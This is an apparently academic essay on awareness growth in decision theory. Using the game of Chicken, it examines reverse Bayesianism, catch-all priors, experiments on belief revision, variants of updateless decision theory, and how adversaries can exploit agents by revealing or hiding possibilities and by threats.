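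Yudkowsky's later rule, which Samin's post takes up, makes unfair demands unprofitable by refusing them at random some of the time. It applies to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. Suppose they are dividing 12 sweets and an even split is fair. If the proposer demands 7, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 6/7. He then expects slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 sweets, so he would do better to ask for 6. If he demands 8, she accepts with a probability far enough below 6/8 that he expects less than if he had demanded 7. When he demands 7, she gets about 4.3 sweets on average, but she would get none if she always refused.

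Alice's 10% chance of crashing follows the same logic, since it is just high enough to make daring slightly worse for her opponent than swerving. But she leaves the normal type with no more than he would get by giving way completely, whereas Yudkowsky's responder leaves the proposer with up to a fair share. Both have to treat a stubborn opponent the same way as a calculating one. One commenter on Samin's post asked about a rock with "$9" painted on it, which stands for a proposer who always demands nine of the ten dollars and can't be deterred. The responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, so she gets about 56 cents on average instead of the dollar she would get by always accepting. She gives up the difference to deter proposers who can be deterred, much as Alice gets −1.9 instead of −1 against the crazy type.

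A proposer who can try again causes more trouble. According to the same discussion, if the responder judges each offer separately, the proposer can open with a very greedy demand and lower it a little after every refusal. If she instead accepts only a fair split after one refusal, he can demand nine dollars out of ten, get it about half the time, and settle for five otherwise, for an average of about seven. Samin suggested rejecting all the early offers and randomising only the response to the final one, but another commenter doubted that a responder can tell a bargaining tactic from an offer that has improved for honest reasons.

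In Chicken, the equivalent of a second offer would be a chance to swerve after seeing the result of Alice's draw. The normal type could then dare first and swerve only if she was going to dare too. That would give him the same advantage as foreseeing the draw, and her randomising would no longer deter him.

### The conditions that remain

For the normal type to exploit Alice through awareness growth in this game, all of the following have to be true:

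- Alice has not thought of the crazy type, and the normal type can do something that brings him to her mind.
- She revises her policy when this happens, and has not already bound herself to stand firm.
- Her new prior for the crazy type is above k/c. If she relies on a sign that some normal predictors can forge, a lower prior may be enough for the forgers.
- She has no reliable way to tell the two types apart.
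- The normal type foresees how she will answer a dare, and her policy affects whether he dares.
- She can't randomise without his foreseeing the draw, or her new prior is so high that yielding is better anyway. With payoffs that mirror each other, that means a prior above about 0.53.

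## How much weight a newly conceived possibility should get

With her original payoffs, Alice yields if her new prior for the crazy type is above 1/10. She has to set this prior without counting the dare as evidence. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew writes that epistemologists have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence, but no satisfactory one for new possibilities. The existing proposals differ on what prior Alice should set.

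### Keeping the old ratios

A popular proposal comes from two economists. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, start from the observation that ordinary learning shortens the list of possibilities, while a discovery can lengthen it. In one of their examples, Columbus could allow for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent. When the list grows, their rule takes probability from the old possibilities in proportion, so that the ratio between any two of them stays the same:

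P_new(A) / P_new(B) = P_old(A) / P_old(B)

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. The main assumption is that if two options lead to the same result in every newly discovered situation, the discovery should not change which one a person prefers.

Suppose Alice is at first aware of two kinds of opponent, and gives 60% to normal predictors and 40% to cautious drivers, who swerve whatever her policy is. Then she thinks of the crazy type. If she gives him 10%, she divides the other 90% in the same ratio of 3 to 2, which makes 54% and 36%. If she gives him 50%, the others get 30% and 20%. If she later ruled out the crazy type, ordinary conditioning would take her back to 60% and 40% in both cases, hence the name "reverse Bayesianism".

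The ratio does affect what Alice should do. Cautious drivers swerve even if she is willing to yield, so that willingness loses her nothing against them. If p is the probability of the crazy type, standing firm is worth −10p and yielding is worth −(0.6 + 0.4p), so she yields when p is above 1/16 instead of 1/10. But reverse Bayesianism is compatible with both p = 5%, at which she stands firm, and p = 10%, at which she yields, so it doesn't determine whether the normal predictor will succeed.

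Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not predict the probability of the new events. They reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply the first prior either, and that in both cases we can infer the missing probabilities from a person's choices. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help Alice, who needs the probability to choose, or the predictor, who has to know what she will choose before he dares.

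Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, looked for an extra assumption that would determine all the new probabilities. They assume that the results of different acts are statistically independent. Whether fracking contaminates groundwater, for example, probably has nothing to do with whether imported gas causes a fire. Assuming independence lets them assign a probability to every combination of results, but only if the person knows how probable the newly discovered result is. In their model she learns this as part of the discovery, whereas Alice learns that crazy drivers are possible but not how probable they are.

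### When a new idea changes an old comparison

Some philosophers also reject the answer the proposal does give. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, raises a problem for a general version of reverse Bayesianism and argues that no plausible restriction of the rule gives the right results. She thinks we must consider the attitudes agents are disposed to have towards propositions they are unaware of. Steele and Stefánsson (2021) also deny that the rule holds in general. As Macé and colleagues summarise the objection, becoming aware of a new possibility may itself be relevant to how likely the old ones are compared with each other.

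Alice could face a case of this kind. When she thinks of drivers who never swerve, she realises that cautious drivers would soon learn to avoid a road where they might meet one. Without any new observation, she concludes that few drivers on this road are cautious, and changes the ratio of normal to cautious drivers from 3 to 2 to 9 to 1. If she gives the crazy type a probability of 8%, then under the old ratio yielding is worth about −0.63 and standing firm −0.8, so she yields. Under the new ratio, yielding is worth about −0.91, so she stands firm. If she kept the old ratio, she would yield and let the normal predictor win because of a comparison she no longer believes.

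In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani's cases by dividing awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises what she is aware of, then extends her beliefs to cover it. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can define a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the extension. On this view, Alice would have to settle how her new list of drivers relates to the old one before deciding which ratios to keep.

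A more recent objection concerns agents who are not quite sure of their prior. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, a preliminary note, considers an agent who has several candidate priors and acts on the one she finds most credible. Suppose she is 99% confident in a prior that makes two hypotheses equally likely, and 1% confident in a prior that makes the first hypothesis twice as likely as the second. When she becomes aware of a new possibility, she can extend each prior in many ways, because the ratio rule does not fix the new possibility's weight. If she spreads her 99% evenly over a hundred extensions of the first prior, each gets 0.99%. If she considers only one extension of the second prior, it keeps the full 1% and becomes the most credible. She then switches from even odds to two to one in favour of the first hypothesis, although she extended every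 prior by the rule.

This result depends on her acting on a single prior. If she averaged over all the priors, her odds wouldn't change. But an agent who discovers that her list of possibilities was defective has some reason to doubt the probabilities she based on it, and this broader point of Schipper's doesn't depend on her using a single prior. Schipper expects reverse Bayesianism to suit ordinary discoveries better than ones that transform how a person sees the world, but still thinks the rule has a promising future in economics.

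### What people do when a new prize appears

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2020), which shares its main title with Karni and Vierø's paper, tests whether people keep the old ratios. The 344 participants, in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe, watched 20 draws from an urn of 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. They didn't know these numbers, and estimated the probability of each prize from the draws, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. The experimenters then brought out a hidden second urn, showed the participants a new prize from it and emptied it into the first. The second urn held 15 balls, worth 15 tokens each in some sessions and 375 in others. The participants then estimated the probabilities again.

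Ideally, the new balls would have been added without warning and would have affected participants' earnings at once, but the researchers worried that this would amount to deception. Instead, some participants got no warning but the new balls did not immediately affect their pay, while others faced immediate consequences but knew that new balls might be added.

Becker and colleagues found no systematic change in the ratio between the two old prizes in three of the four treatments. In the fourth, where participants had been warned and saw the high prize, 61 of 100 moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, though the average change was very small. Across all four treatments, only about a fifth of participants kept the ratio exactly and most of the rest changed it slightly, so the rule describes the group better than each individual.

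The combined estimates for the two old prizes fell by 18 to 24 percentage points on average, depending on the treatment, which is roughly the weight the new prize got. Its true share was 20%. So people can give a new possibility about the right weight when they have just watched someone add it to an urn, but Alice has no comparable evidence.

In a second experiment, Becker and colleagues had 174 students at Warwick Business School draw 30 times from each of four virtual urns, which held marbles of two, three or four colours. After each draw, the students estimated the share of every colour they had seen and of any other colour the urn might contain. The ratios between their estimates again showed no systematic change when a new colour appeared, after a correction for the number of tests.

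Neither experiment tests the objection from Mahtani and from Steele and Stefánsson, because the new balls left the old ones unchanged and anyone who understood the procedure had good reason to keep the ratio. The published version of the study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), also covers situations in which the whole regime might change. Participants in those situations eventually replaced their old model with a completely different one. People seem to keep the old ratios when they think the old world is still part of the new one, and Alice would have to decide whether that is true of her drivers.

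### Keeping some probability in reserve

Alice could have prepared for surprises by giving some probability to "an opponent of a kind I haven't thought of". Philosophers call such a possibility a catch-all. Many of them think that catch-alls are defective and that Bayesian theory therefore can't handle awareness growth without amendment. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson disagrees. She argues that awareness growth is gaining the ability to draw finer distinctions, and that orthodox Bayesian theory is well suited to it.

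Schipper illustrates a catch-all with an urn. An agent gives 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to any colour she hasn't seen. When she draws a green ball, she keeps her probabilities for red and blue and divides the remaining 1/4 between green and the colours she still hasn't seen. This is stricter than reverse Bayesianism, which only requires the old possibilities to keep the ratios between their probabilities.

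A catch-all would limit how much weight the crazy type could get. If Alice had reserved 5% and took his probability only from there, he could get at most 5%, so she would stand firm and the normal predictor would have no reason to dare. With a reserve of 20%, she might yield. Alice would still have to choose the size of the reserve without being able to describe the possibilities it is for.

People often keep no reserve. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 182 of the 193 participants who knew that new balls might be added still gave estimates for the two known prizes that added up to 100%. The students in the second experiment, whom the researchers asked explicitly about other colours, did keep a reserve, and about a third still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws. But when a new colour turned up, the students gave that colour and the remaining reserve more probability in total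 than they had given the reserve before. The researchers call this an unpacking bias. Some increase would be reasonable, since the students had just drawn a marble of that colour. But if merely naming a possibility has the same effect, a small reserve would protect Alice less than it appears to, because she would give the crazy type more than his share of it as soon as she had a name for him.

### Counting hypotheses, or asking where crazy drivers come from

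The principle of indifference gives every hypothesis the same probability. Macé and colleagues use it as a deliberately unrealistic example. Alice has two hypotheses about her opponent, so she assigns the crazy type a probability of 1/2 and yields.

However, the result depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she splits the crazy type into drivers who dare by mistake, drivers with strange preferences and drivers who have already committed themselves, those three types get a combined weight of 3/4. If she keeps one crazy type and distinguishes ten varieties of normal predictor, the crazy type gets 1/11 and she stands firm. An adversary who can influence how she describes her opponents can therefore change her policy without telling her about any new kind of behaviour.

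Macé and colleagues also mention giving more weight to simple or natural hypotheses. That may not help Alice against the normal type either, since "he always dares" is a simpler hypothesis than "he foresees my policy and chooses the best response to it".

They consider it slightly more realistic for her to ask what kinds of evolutionary process might have shaped her opponents. A simple population shows what such reasoning could look like (the model is only an illustration). Every driver either always dares or always swerves, drivers meet at random, and whichever kind does better becomes more common. The payoffs are Alice's, with −0.5 for each driver when both swerve. If a share h of the population always dares, then on average:

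- a driver who always dares gets −10h
- a driver who always swerves gets −h − 0.5(1 − h)

The two are equal when h is about 0.05. Daring does better and spreads when h is lower, and crashes make it less common when h is higher. If Alice thought her crazy drivers came from a population like this, she would give them a probability of about 5% and stand firm. But if drivers had lost only 2 in a crash while the population was evolving, perhaps because cars used to be slower, the share that always dares would have settled at one third. If Alice used that share as her estimate and now stood to lose 10 in a crash, she would yield.

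Unlike the principle of indifference, this method gives the same answer however the hypotheses are labeled. But it requires Alice to know a good deal about her opponents' history, and she has only just thought of the crazy type.

### Revealing one possibility and hiding another

So far the adversary has revealed only the crazy type. An adversary who knows of several possibilities Alice has missed can also choose which to reveal, as a seller or a political candidate can. The numbers below are illustrative.

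Suppose Alice gives the crazy type a probability of 0.15 when she thinks of him, and so she yields. She has not thought of a bluffer, who pretends to be crazy but foresees her policy and swerves if she would stand firm. The bluffer behaves exactly like the normal type, so her threshold is still 0.10. If she becomes aware of him too, gives him a probability of 0.4 and keeps the other types' probabilities in the same ratio, the crazy type's probability falls to 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 and she stands firm. Any probability above 1/3 for the bluffer has this effect.

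| Alice is aware of | Normal | Crazy | Bluffer | Value of standing firm | Value of yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal type only | 1 | – | – | 0 | −1 |
| Normal and crazy types | 0.85 | 0.15 | – | −1.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.40 | −0.9 | −1 |

The normal predictor therefore wants Alice to think of the crazy type and not of the bluffer. He can arrange this without saying anything false. If she knows only about the crazy type, he dares and she swerves, but if she knows about both, he has to swerve.

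Alice's revision in the original game was the best policy according to the most complete view she ever reached, but here it is best only according to the incomplete view that the adversary chose for her. Yielding is worth −1 and her original policy −0.9 under the prior she would have if she knew about all three types, so she would have done better on average if she had learned nothing.

The result also depends on where the bluffer's probability comes from. Under reverse Bayesianism, it comes from both old types in proportion to their probabilities. But Alice might decide that a bluffer is a kind of normal predictor and take his probability only from the normal type. The crazy type then stays at 0.15, so she yields whether or not she has thought of the bluffer, and the adversary gains nothing by hiding him. Or she might decide that some of the drivers she had counted as crazy are bluffers.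 Moving slightly more than 0.05 from the crazy type to the bluffer is then enough to make her stand firm.

Even the order in which she thinks of the two types can matter. Suppose she gives each new type a fixed probability when she thinks of him, 0.15 for the crazy type and 0.4 for the bluffer, and reduces the others in proportion. The crazy type ends up with 0.09 if she thinks of him first, but 0.15 if she thinks of him second, which is enough to make her yield. She has the same three hypotheses and follows reverse Bayesianism in both cases, so an adversary who controls the order can choose her policy.

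Macé and colleagues favour a method that would avoid this, in which the agent applies her principles for assigning priors to the whole list of possibilities each time it grows. Her prior then depends on which possibilities are on the list, not on the order in which she thought of them. The adversary could still keep a possibility from her. Macé and colleagues also want agents to be able to revise their principles when they discover better ones, although they are not certain that better ones exist. The adversary could then also influence Alice's prior by showing her an argument for a principle that gives the crazy type more weight.

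## Three rules for revising a commitment

Suppose Alice has settled on a new prior for the crazy type. She still has to decide whether to let it change her policy. Macé and colleagues compare three rules she could follow:

- The closed-minded rule (closed-minded updatelessness) is to ignore awareness growth and keep to the current policy.
- The ex ante rule (ex ante optimal open-minded updatelessness, or EA-OMU) is to set a new prior each time awareness grows, and then switch to the policy that is best by that prior from the starting point, among those that fit what the agent has already done.
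- The guarded rule (unexploitable open-minded updatelessness, or UE-OMU) is to revise in the same way, unless this would make the agent exploitable by awareness growth. In that case the agent accepts only policies that were acceptable before its awareness grew.

If Alice gives the crazy type a probability of 1/2, the rules have these results:

| Rule | Alice's answer to a dare | Against the normal type | Against the crazy type | Overall |
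|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Stand firm | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Ex ante | Yield once aware | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Guarded | Stand firm | 0 | −10 | −5 |

The closed-minded and guarded rules coincide here because yielding would let the normal type exploit Alice. They differ when nobody can take advantage of the revision. Suppose that half the drivers are crazy and the other half are cautious and swerve whatever her policy is. Under the guarded rule, Alice may yield to dares. She then gets 0 against cautious drivers and −1 against crazy ones, or −0.5 overall. Under the closed-minded rule, she still crashes into every crazy driver and gets −5.

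### Why no rule meets both standards

Alice's overall payoff from a policy is an average over the types of opponent she might meet:

U(σ) = the sum, over all types t, of P(t) × U(σ against t)

A policy is ex ante optimal if it maximizes this sum. To be unexploitable, Alice must never make a revision that lowers her payoff against a type whose best move is to make her aware of something. But a revision can raise the sum while lowering one of its terms. When p is 1/2, yielding adds 4.5 to the crazy type's term and subtracts 0.5 from the normal type's. After a dare, Alice can only stand firm, which is not ex ante optimal, or yield, which makes her exploitable, so no rule for choosing between these policies can satisfy both standards.

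This proves only that no rule can satisfy both standards in every game. The standards agree in Chicken when p is below 1/10, because standing firm is then best by the new prior too. They also agree when p is 1/2 if Alice can deter the normal type by randomising, which she can do when his payoffs mirror hers and he can't predict the result of the draw.

### Whose probabilities should count

Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante rule and think the guarded rule gives too much importance to avoiding exploitation. Dagon, a commenter on their post, argued for irrevocable commitments because any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in a commitment race. If Alice is nearly certain she is moving first against a rational opponent, she should commit to daring, and being able to back out only hurts her if he commits in the meantime. Dagon added that her losses depend on how many of her opponents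 are actually crazy.

Macé and colleagues replied that the open-minded Alice loses value to exploiters, but not expected value in the sense that matters. When she first commits, she knows she may have overlooked something. By agreeing to revise, she defers to a later version of herself who has overlooked less.

Both sides have a point, because they use different probabilities. If the actual share of crazy drivers is s, Alice loses an average of 10s per game by standing firm and 1 by yielding. So if s is below 1/10, the closed-minded rule serves her better, whatever she believes. The rule suits an agent that overweights dangers it has just thought of, as people might do because of the unpacking bias that Becker and colleagues found. But Alice can't look up s, and if she trusts her new prior as an estimate of it, she has no reason to prefer a policy that does worse by that estimate.

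Dagon also suggested that Alice could be more cautious from the start if she knows her model is imperfect. Macé and colleagues agreed that she should keep a catch-all for possibilities she has missed, and that this might prevent some bad commitments. But the catch-all doesn't settle what she should do once she has thought of the crazy type. She must still judge her policy either by the prior she had or by the one she now thinks she should have had.

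Macé and colleagues also argue that the ex ante rule makes thinking safer. They worry that an agent will commit on poor priors because it thinks considering anything further is dangerous. An agent that follows the ex ante rule can keep thinking, because it will judge its commitments by its fuller awareness. Kokotajlo objected that agents would still race to influence each other's awareness. Macé and colleagues replied that the rule gives others an incentive to make an agent that follows it aware only of things it would have wanted to know from the outset.

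The claim is too strong if an adversary can choose what to reveal. If he mentions the crazy type but not the bluffer, Alice can end up worse off than if she had heard of neither.

The guarded rule is also attractive because nobody can profit from making Alice revise her policy, but she can still benefit from discoveries that no adversary can use against her. Its drawback is that it does not depend on how likely exploitation is or how much she would lose from it.

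Suppose that half the drivers are crazy and carry a sticker, and that one in a hundred normal predictors can forge it. If Alice yields only to cars with the sticker, then in every hundred games she loses 50 points to crazy drivers and half a point to forgers. The guarded rule forbids this policy because the forgers would be exploiting her. She therefore has to stand firm against everyone, which avoids the half-point loss to forgers but loses her 500 points in crashes with crazy drivers.

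### When the old plan cannot be followed

Macé and colleagues point out that the closed-minded rule does not always give an answer, because an agent may become aware that the act it planned is impossible. For example, if a board game player plans to move a piece through a gap and her opponent shows her that the rules forbid it, she can't ignore this discovery and make the move anyway.

They don't consider this a serious problem, since whenever its plan breaks down, the agent could revise open-mindedly or follow the possible policy closest to the one it intended. The second option requires some measure of closeness. A buyer might plan to walk out if the price goes above $16,000, then learn that he has already given up the right to walk out. The closest policy to his plan might be never to raise his offer, or to pay as little over $16,000 as he can.

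An adversary could also exploit either repair. If the agent becomes open-minded whenever its plan is impossible, an adversary who knows of an obstacle can get the agent to revise its plan by mentioning it. The closed-minded rule therefore protects an agent reliably only while the agent can still carry out its plan.

### Choosing to become closed-minded

An agent may follow the ex ante rule for a while and then decide to fix its policy for good. Macé and colleagues think that at least one of these conditions must hold for an agent to want this:

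- Revising takes more computation than keeping to a fixed policy.
- The agent believes that further revision could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't endorse now.
- Others respond differently to an agent with a fixed policy, perhaps because they can simulate it more easily.

If Alice expects her opponents to choose which possibilities she hears about, she has a reason of the second kind. The third kind could matter even when she would stand firm anyway. Suppose she would give the crazy type a probability of 0.05, but a normal driver who can't predict her perfectly guesses that she would give it 0.2. He expects her to yield, so he dares, and they crash. If she had fixed her policy where he could see it, he would have swerved.

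To weigh these reasons properly, an agent needs beliefs about what it will believe after its awareness grows, and Macé and colleagues say that their framework doesn't model such beliefs. In the original game, an unaware Alice is certain that every opponent will swerve, so she expects to get 0 under all three rules. A small saving in computation would be enough to make her choose the closed-minded rule.

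### Acting on initial credences

The ex ante rule resembles one that Meacham constructed in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) for agents who cannot bind themselves. In one of his cases, taken from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends up with −9.

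Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne had argued that this is no mark against standard decision theory, since an Eve who could bind herself would stop in time. Meacham objects that this only says she would be all right in some other situation. An Eve who can't bind herself could still avoid disaster by following a different rule, which he calls cohesive decision theory. Under this rule, she does what she would have bound herself to do at the beginning. She ranks each comprehensive strategy (CS), which specifies an act for every decision she might face, by its "cohesive expected utility":

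CoEU(CS) = the sum, over all possibilities w, of ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here ic(w : CS) is her initial credence, or degree of belief, that w comes about if she follows the strategy, and iu(w) is the utility she initially gave to w. She needs no willpower and no earlier plan. Her acts still depend on what she has learned, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different states of belief.

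The rule depends on what "initial" means. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first credences a person happened to have. He prefers something like "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. He also mentions the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. If Alice used her actual first credences, she would judge her policy by a prior that leaves out the crazy type, as she would under the closed-minded rule.

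When a commenter mentioned the resemblance, Macé and colleagues singled out the version with ur-priors, provided we read an ur-prior as the prior an agent would or should have had if it had been more aware. This reading leads to the ex ante rule. It also goes beyond *Binding and Its Consequences*, which does not discuss awareness growth or an adversary who causes it.

Meacham gives a second version for an agent who is unsure what her initial credences were. The agent calculates the value of each strategy under every candidate set of credences, then averages those values, weighted by how likely she now thinks each candidate is. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that she should have given the crazy type a probability of 0.02 or 0.3. Standing firm is worth −0.2 under the first prior and −3 under the second, for an average of −1.6, so she yields. She would have stood firm if she had been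 sure of 0.02.

Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seemed reasonable by her initial credences when she now has better ones. He replied that this objection begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by one's current credences. He thinks we should accept a decision rule because it gives intuitively correct verdicts, and he claims only that his rule looks more attractive once we consider where the alternatives fail.

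The rule also has odd results. Suppose a predictor has put a million dollars in the first of two boxes if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box. The second box always holds a thousand dollars, and the agent can see into both. One version of the rule tells the agent to leave the thousand even if she sees that the first box is empty. Alice follows similar reasoning if she stands firm while a crazy driver comes straight at her, and people who find her behaviour absurd will not find Meacham's reply persuasive.

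### Paying every week for the same coin

Under the ex ante rule, an agent changes its prior when its list of possibilities grows. Demski (2024) argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) that an updateless agent may need to change its prior even when the list stays the same. His main example is a bet with Omega, an imaginary being that can simulate what people do.

Omega flips a fair coin, which lands tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what the agent does after tails, and given it $10,000 if it paid up. Judged from before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth:

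1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

So an updateless agent pays. A week later Omega returns with the same request about the same coin and explains that it will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week instead, as long as the simulated agent paid. The calculation is the same each week, so the agent never stops paying. After a hundred weeks the agent has handed over $10,000 for the sake of a world it has known since the first week isn't the real one. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay at first will feel foolish by then.

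In his second example, an agent begins with a 50% probability of finding itself in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone with a policy of choosing afresh after each observation. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse Omega's bet even when it can see that it is on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but a broad prior includes many such strange worlds. Any of them could change its behaviour, so knowing that an agent is updateless is not enough to predict how it will play Chicken.

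Demski considers a condition he calls Eventual Learning, under which the agent plans from a prior that lags behind what it knows but eventually includes every observation. If the lag were one year, the agent would pay Omega for a year and then stop. It would still accept bets on newly flipped coins, because its prior would not yet include their results. Demski uses the condition mainly to show that updateless agents can refuse to learn in a way that seems bad, and he doesn't commit himself to it as a norm of rationality.

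Demski also sketches an alternative in which the possible worlds bargain with each other. Suppose the agent has $500 and Omega will come five times. One standard of fair bargaining is to maximise the product of what the agent ends up with after heads and after tails. If the agent pays twice, it ends up with $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails, for a product of 6,150,000. Paying three times gives 6,100,000, and paying every time gives zero, because the agent has nothing left after tails. By this standard the agent should pay twice, though Demski calls the analysis hand-wavy.

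Much of the essay is a dialogue with a critic who says that an agent has to trust its own prior. Demski answers by supposing that we want to give an AI system our own prior, but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. We would want the system to find out which candidate is right and act on it, instead of planning forever from a 50-50 mixture of the two. He thinks we are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

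This is close to what Macé and colleagues allow when they let an agent revise its principles for setting priors. Meacham's second version also allows it, since the agent weights the candidate priors by its current beliefs. But under the ex ante rule, the agent would pay Omega forever, because it knew from the beginning that the coin could land either way. Demski would let the agent eventually take account of how the coin landed.

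If an agent learns in this way, an adversary may be able to exploit it with ordinary evidence. Suppose Alice gives the crazy type a probability of 0.05 and meets the same driver repeatedly. She stands firm for N meetings, then takes his dares into account, decides that he is crazy and starts to yield. If his payoffs mirror hers, a normal driver who always dares loses 9 more in each of the N crashes than he would by swerving, and gains 1 in every meeting afterwards. Pretending to be crazy therefore benefits him if he expects more than 9N meetings after she starts to yield. Waiting longer before she learns makes Alice safer from this tactic, but it also means more crashes if her opponent really is crazy.

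### Deciding in advance what to respond to

How quickly to learn is part of a wider trade-off. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, considers this trade-off unavoidable. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can respond well in some situations, but other agents may exploit that dependence. Ignoring the information makes the agent safer from exploitation but unable to adapt. Soto argues that no rule can settle the choice independently of the agent's beliefs. An updateless agent has to decide from its prior, before it knows how useful the information will be.

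In a comment on the post, Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness has nothing to do with being afraid of information. An updateless agent can learn anything and still respond as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed and called his description of agents as "scared" of learning a caricature. He said the problem is deciding which acts should depend on which information. Agents with different priors will decide this differently, and their policies may then clash.

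Awareness growth makes Yudkowsky's answer harder to apply. Alice's past self had no wishes about the crazy type, because she had never thought of him. Under the closed-minded rule, Alice follows the plan her past self made without considering him, while under the ex ante rule, she does what her past self would have wanted if she had thought of him. Both rules are ways of respecting a past self, but they lead to opposite actions when Alice sees a dare.

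Soto doesn't think that open-minded updatelessness removes the trade-off. He sees it as a search for partial commitments that look good given our present knowledge of game theory. A commenter defended the ex ante rule against this view. If an agent knows of a specific reason why further revision would harm it, such as opponents who punish agents that revise, following the rule can lead it to stop revising. If it knows of none, assuming that revision does harm would be arbitrary. This defence works for dangers the agent can already describe. But the unaware Alice has no specific reason to expect trouble, and the normal predictor exploits her anyway.

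The 2023 post concentrates on one committed agent facing an opponent who adapts to it, but Soto is also concerned about both sides committing from their own priors. If each expects the other to give way, both may stand firm and end up in conflict. He is not convinced that very intelligent AI systems would avoid this. Some tasks get easier as an agent becomes more capable, but beating a copy of itself at the board game Go doesn't, because the copy improves too. Soto thinks reaching agreements that waste nothing is similar, since better reasoners also find better ways of getting a larger share.

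Another commenter proposed that an agent should update on the results of its own calculations but never on observations. Thinking would then never put the agent at a disadvantage by its own standards, though the commenter accepted that the agent would do worse in some unusual cases. Soto answered that philosophers have found no sharp boundary between the two kinds of information, and that other agents might not respect the boundary even if there were one. Alice's case is hard to classify. The normal predictor's dare is an observation, but it prompts her to work out how likely crazy drivers were to begin with, which is closer to a calculation.

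## Threats that work only once the target learns of them

A threat can change what its target does only if the target hears of it. So in Schelling's example of bargaining by letter, it helps to be out of reach or ignorant, as long as the other side knows that you are. *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) illustrates the idea with two people about to collide on a crowded street. The one who has noticed steps aside, while the distracted one walks straight on. Someone who sees the collision coming can also stare at the ground and pretend not to have noticed.

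Alice is likewise protected from the normal predictor as long as she is unaware of the crazy type. But if she is open-minded, he can make her aware of that type just by daring.

### Kokotajlo's objection and the reply

Kokotajlo pressed this point in the comments on the 2023 post. Suppose that every agent is updateless and open-minded. If one agent behaves in a "crazy" way that the others hadn't expected, they add this behaviour to their priors, perhaps with substantial probability. By their new priors, they should have committed to accommodating it, so they accommodate it. Agents that foresee this have a reason to commit to crazy policies, which Kokotajlo sees as the same commitment race.

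He granted that an agent's prior may be harder to influence than its current beliefs, since only behaviour it had not already listed would change the prior. He doubted that this removes the whole problem, and wanted to see how much of it does go away.

Kokotajlo imagined an adversary who recognises that an agent follows the ex ante rule and threatens it. When the agent learns of the threat, its awareness grows and it gives in. He asked how this was any better than ordinary exploitation, in which someone finds out that you give in to threats and threatens you for that reason. Macé and colleagues answered that they didn't see why this kind of exploitation was objectionable, since normal predictors would have exploited a fully aware Alice too.

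In reply, Macé and colleagues distinguished between Alice knowing from the start that her opponent will dare and her knowing only that some drivers never swerve. They meant the second case, and they asked whether Kokotajlo thought she should stand firm however probable such drivers were. If he did, he was objecting to yielding in general, and his objection had little to do with awareness. In the same reply, they claimed that others would have an incentive to reveal only what the agent would have wanted to know.

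### Would Alice have wanted to know?

The reply is convincing if the danger exists whatever Alice does. In the original game, the crazy drivers are on the road anyway, and if they make up more than a tenth of her opponents, she is better off knowing about them. Kokotajlo's adversary, however, makes his threat only because he expects her to yield. Whether the reply applies to him depends on how he forms that expectation.

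An opponent who foresees Alice's policy before he binds himself is a normal predictor, and she should not count him as crazy. Suppose 4 in 100 opponents will dare whatever she does, while the other 96 dare only if they foresee that she will yield. Standing firm is worth −0.4 to her and yielding −1, so a fully aware Alice stands firm and the 96 do not dare. An open-minded Alice does the same if she classifies her opponents correctly. But if she mistakes just seven of the 96 for drivers who would dare anyway, she estimates that 11% are crazy and yields to all 100.

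Now suppose that the adversary can't foresee Alice's policy and commits to his threat based on a guess about how people in general respond. Threats arrive by letter. Alice loses 1 if she gives in and 10 if someone carries out a threat against her. Of every hundred possible threateners, five threaten everybody. The other 95 assume that most people give in, but they commit to a threat only if they can see a letterbox.

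If Alice has a letterbox, all hundred have already bound themselves by the time she reads their letters. She would lose 10 each time she refused, so she gives in and loses 1 to each. If she has no letterbox, the 95 don't bother, and she loses 10 to each of the other five, an average of 0.5 across all hundred. Alice would take the letterbox down beforehand if she were fully aware, but if she has never thought of threats by post, she leaves it up, and the first letter makes her aware of them only after the senders have bound themselves.

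The claim about incentives fails in this case because it covers only how Alice should respond to threats that already exist. Once a threat is binding, she wants to know about it, in the sense that she is better off reading the letter than ignoring it. But the 95 made their threats only because they could tell her about them, and she would have been better off if they couldn't.

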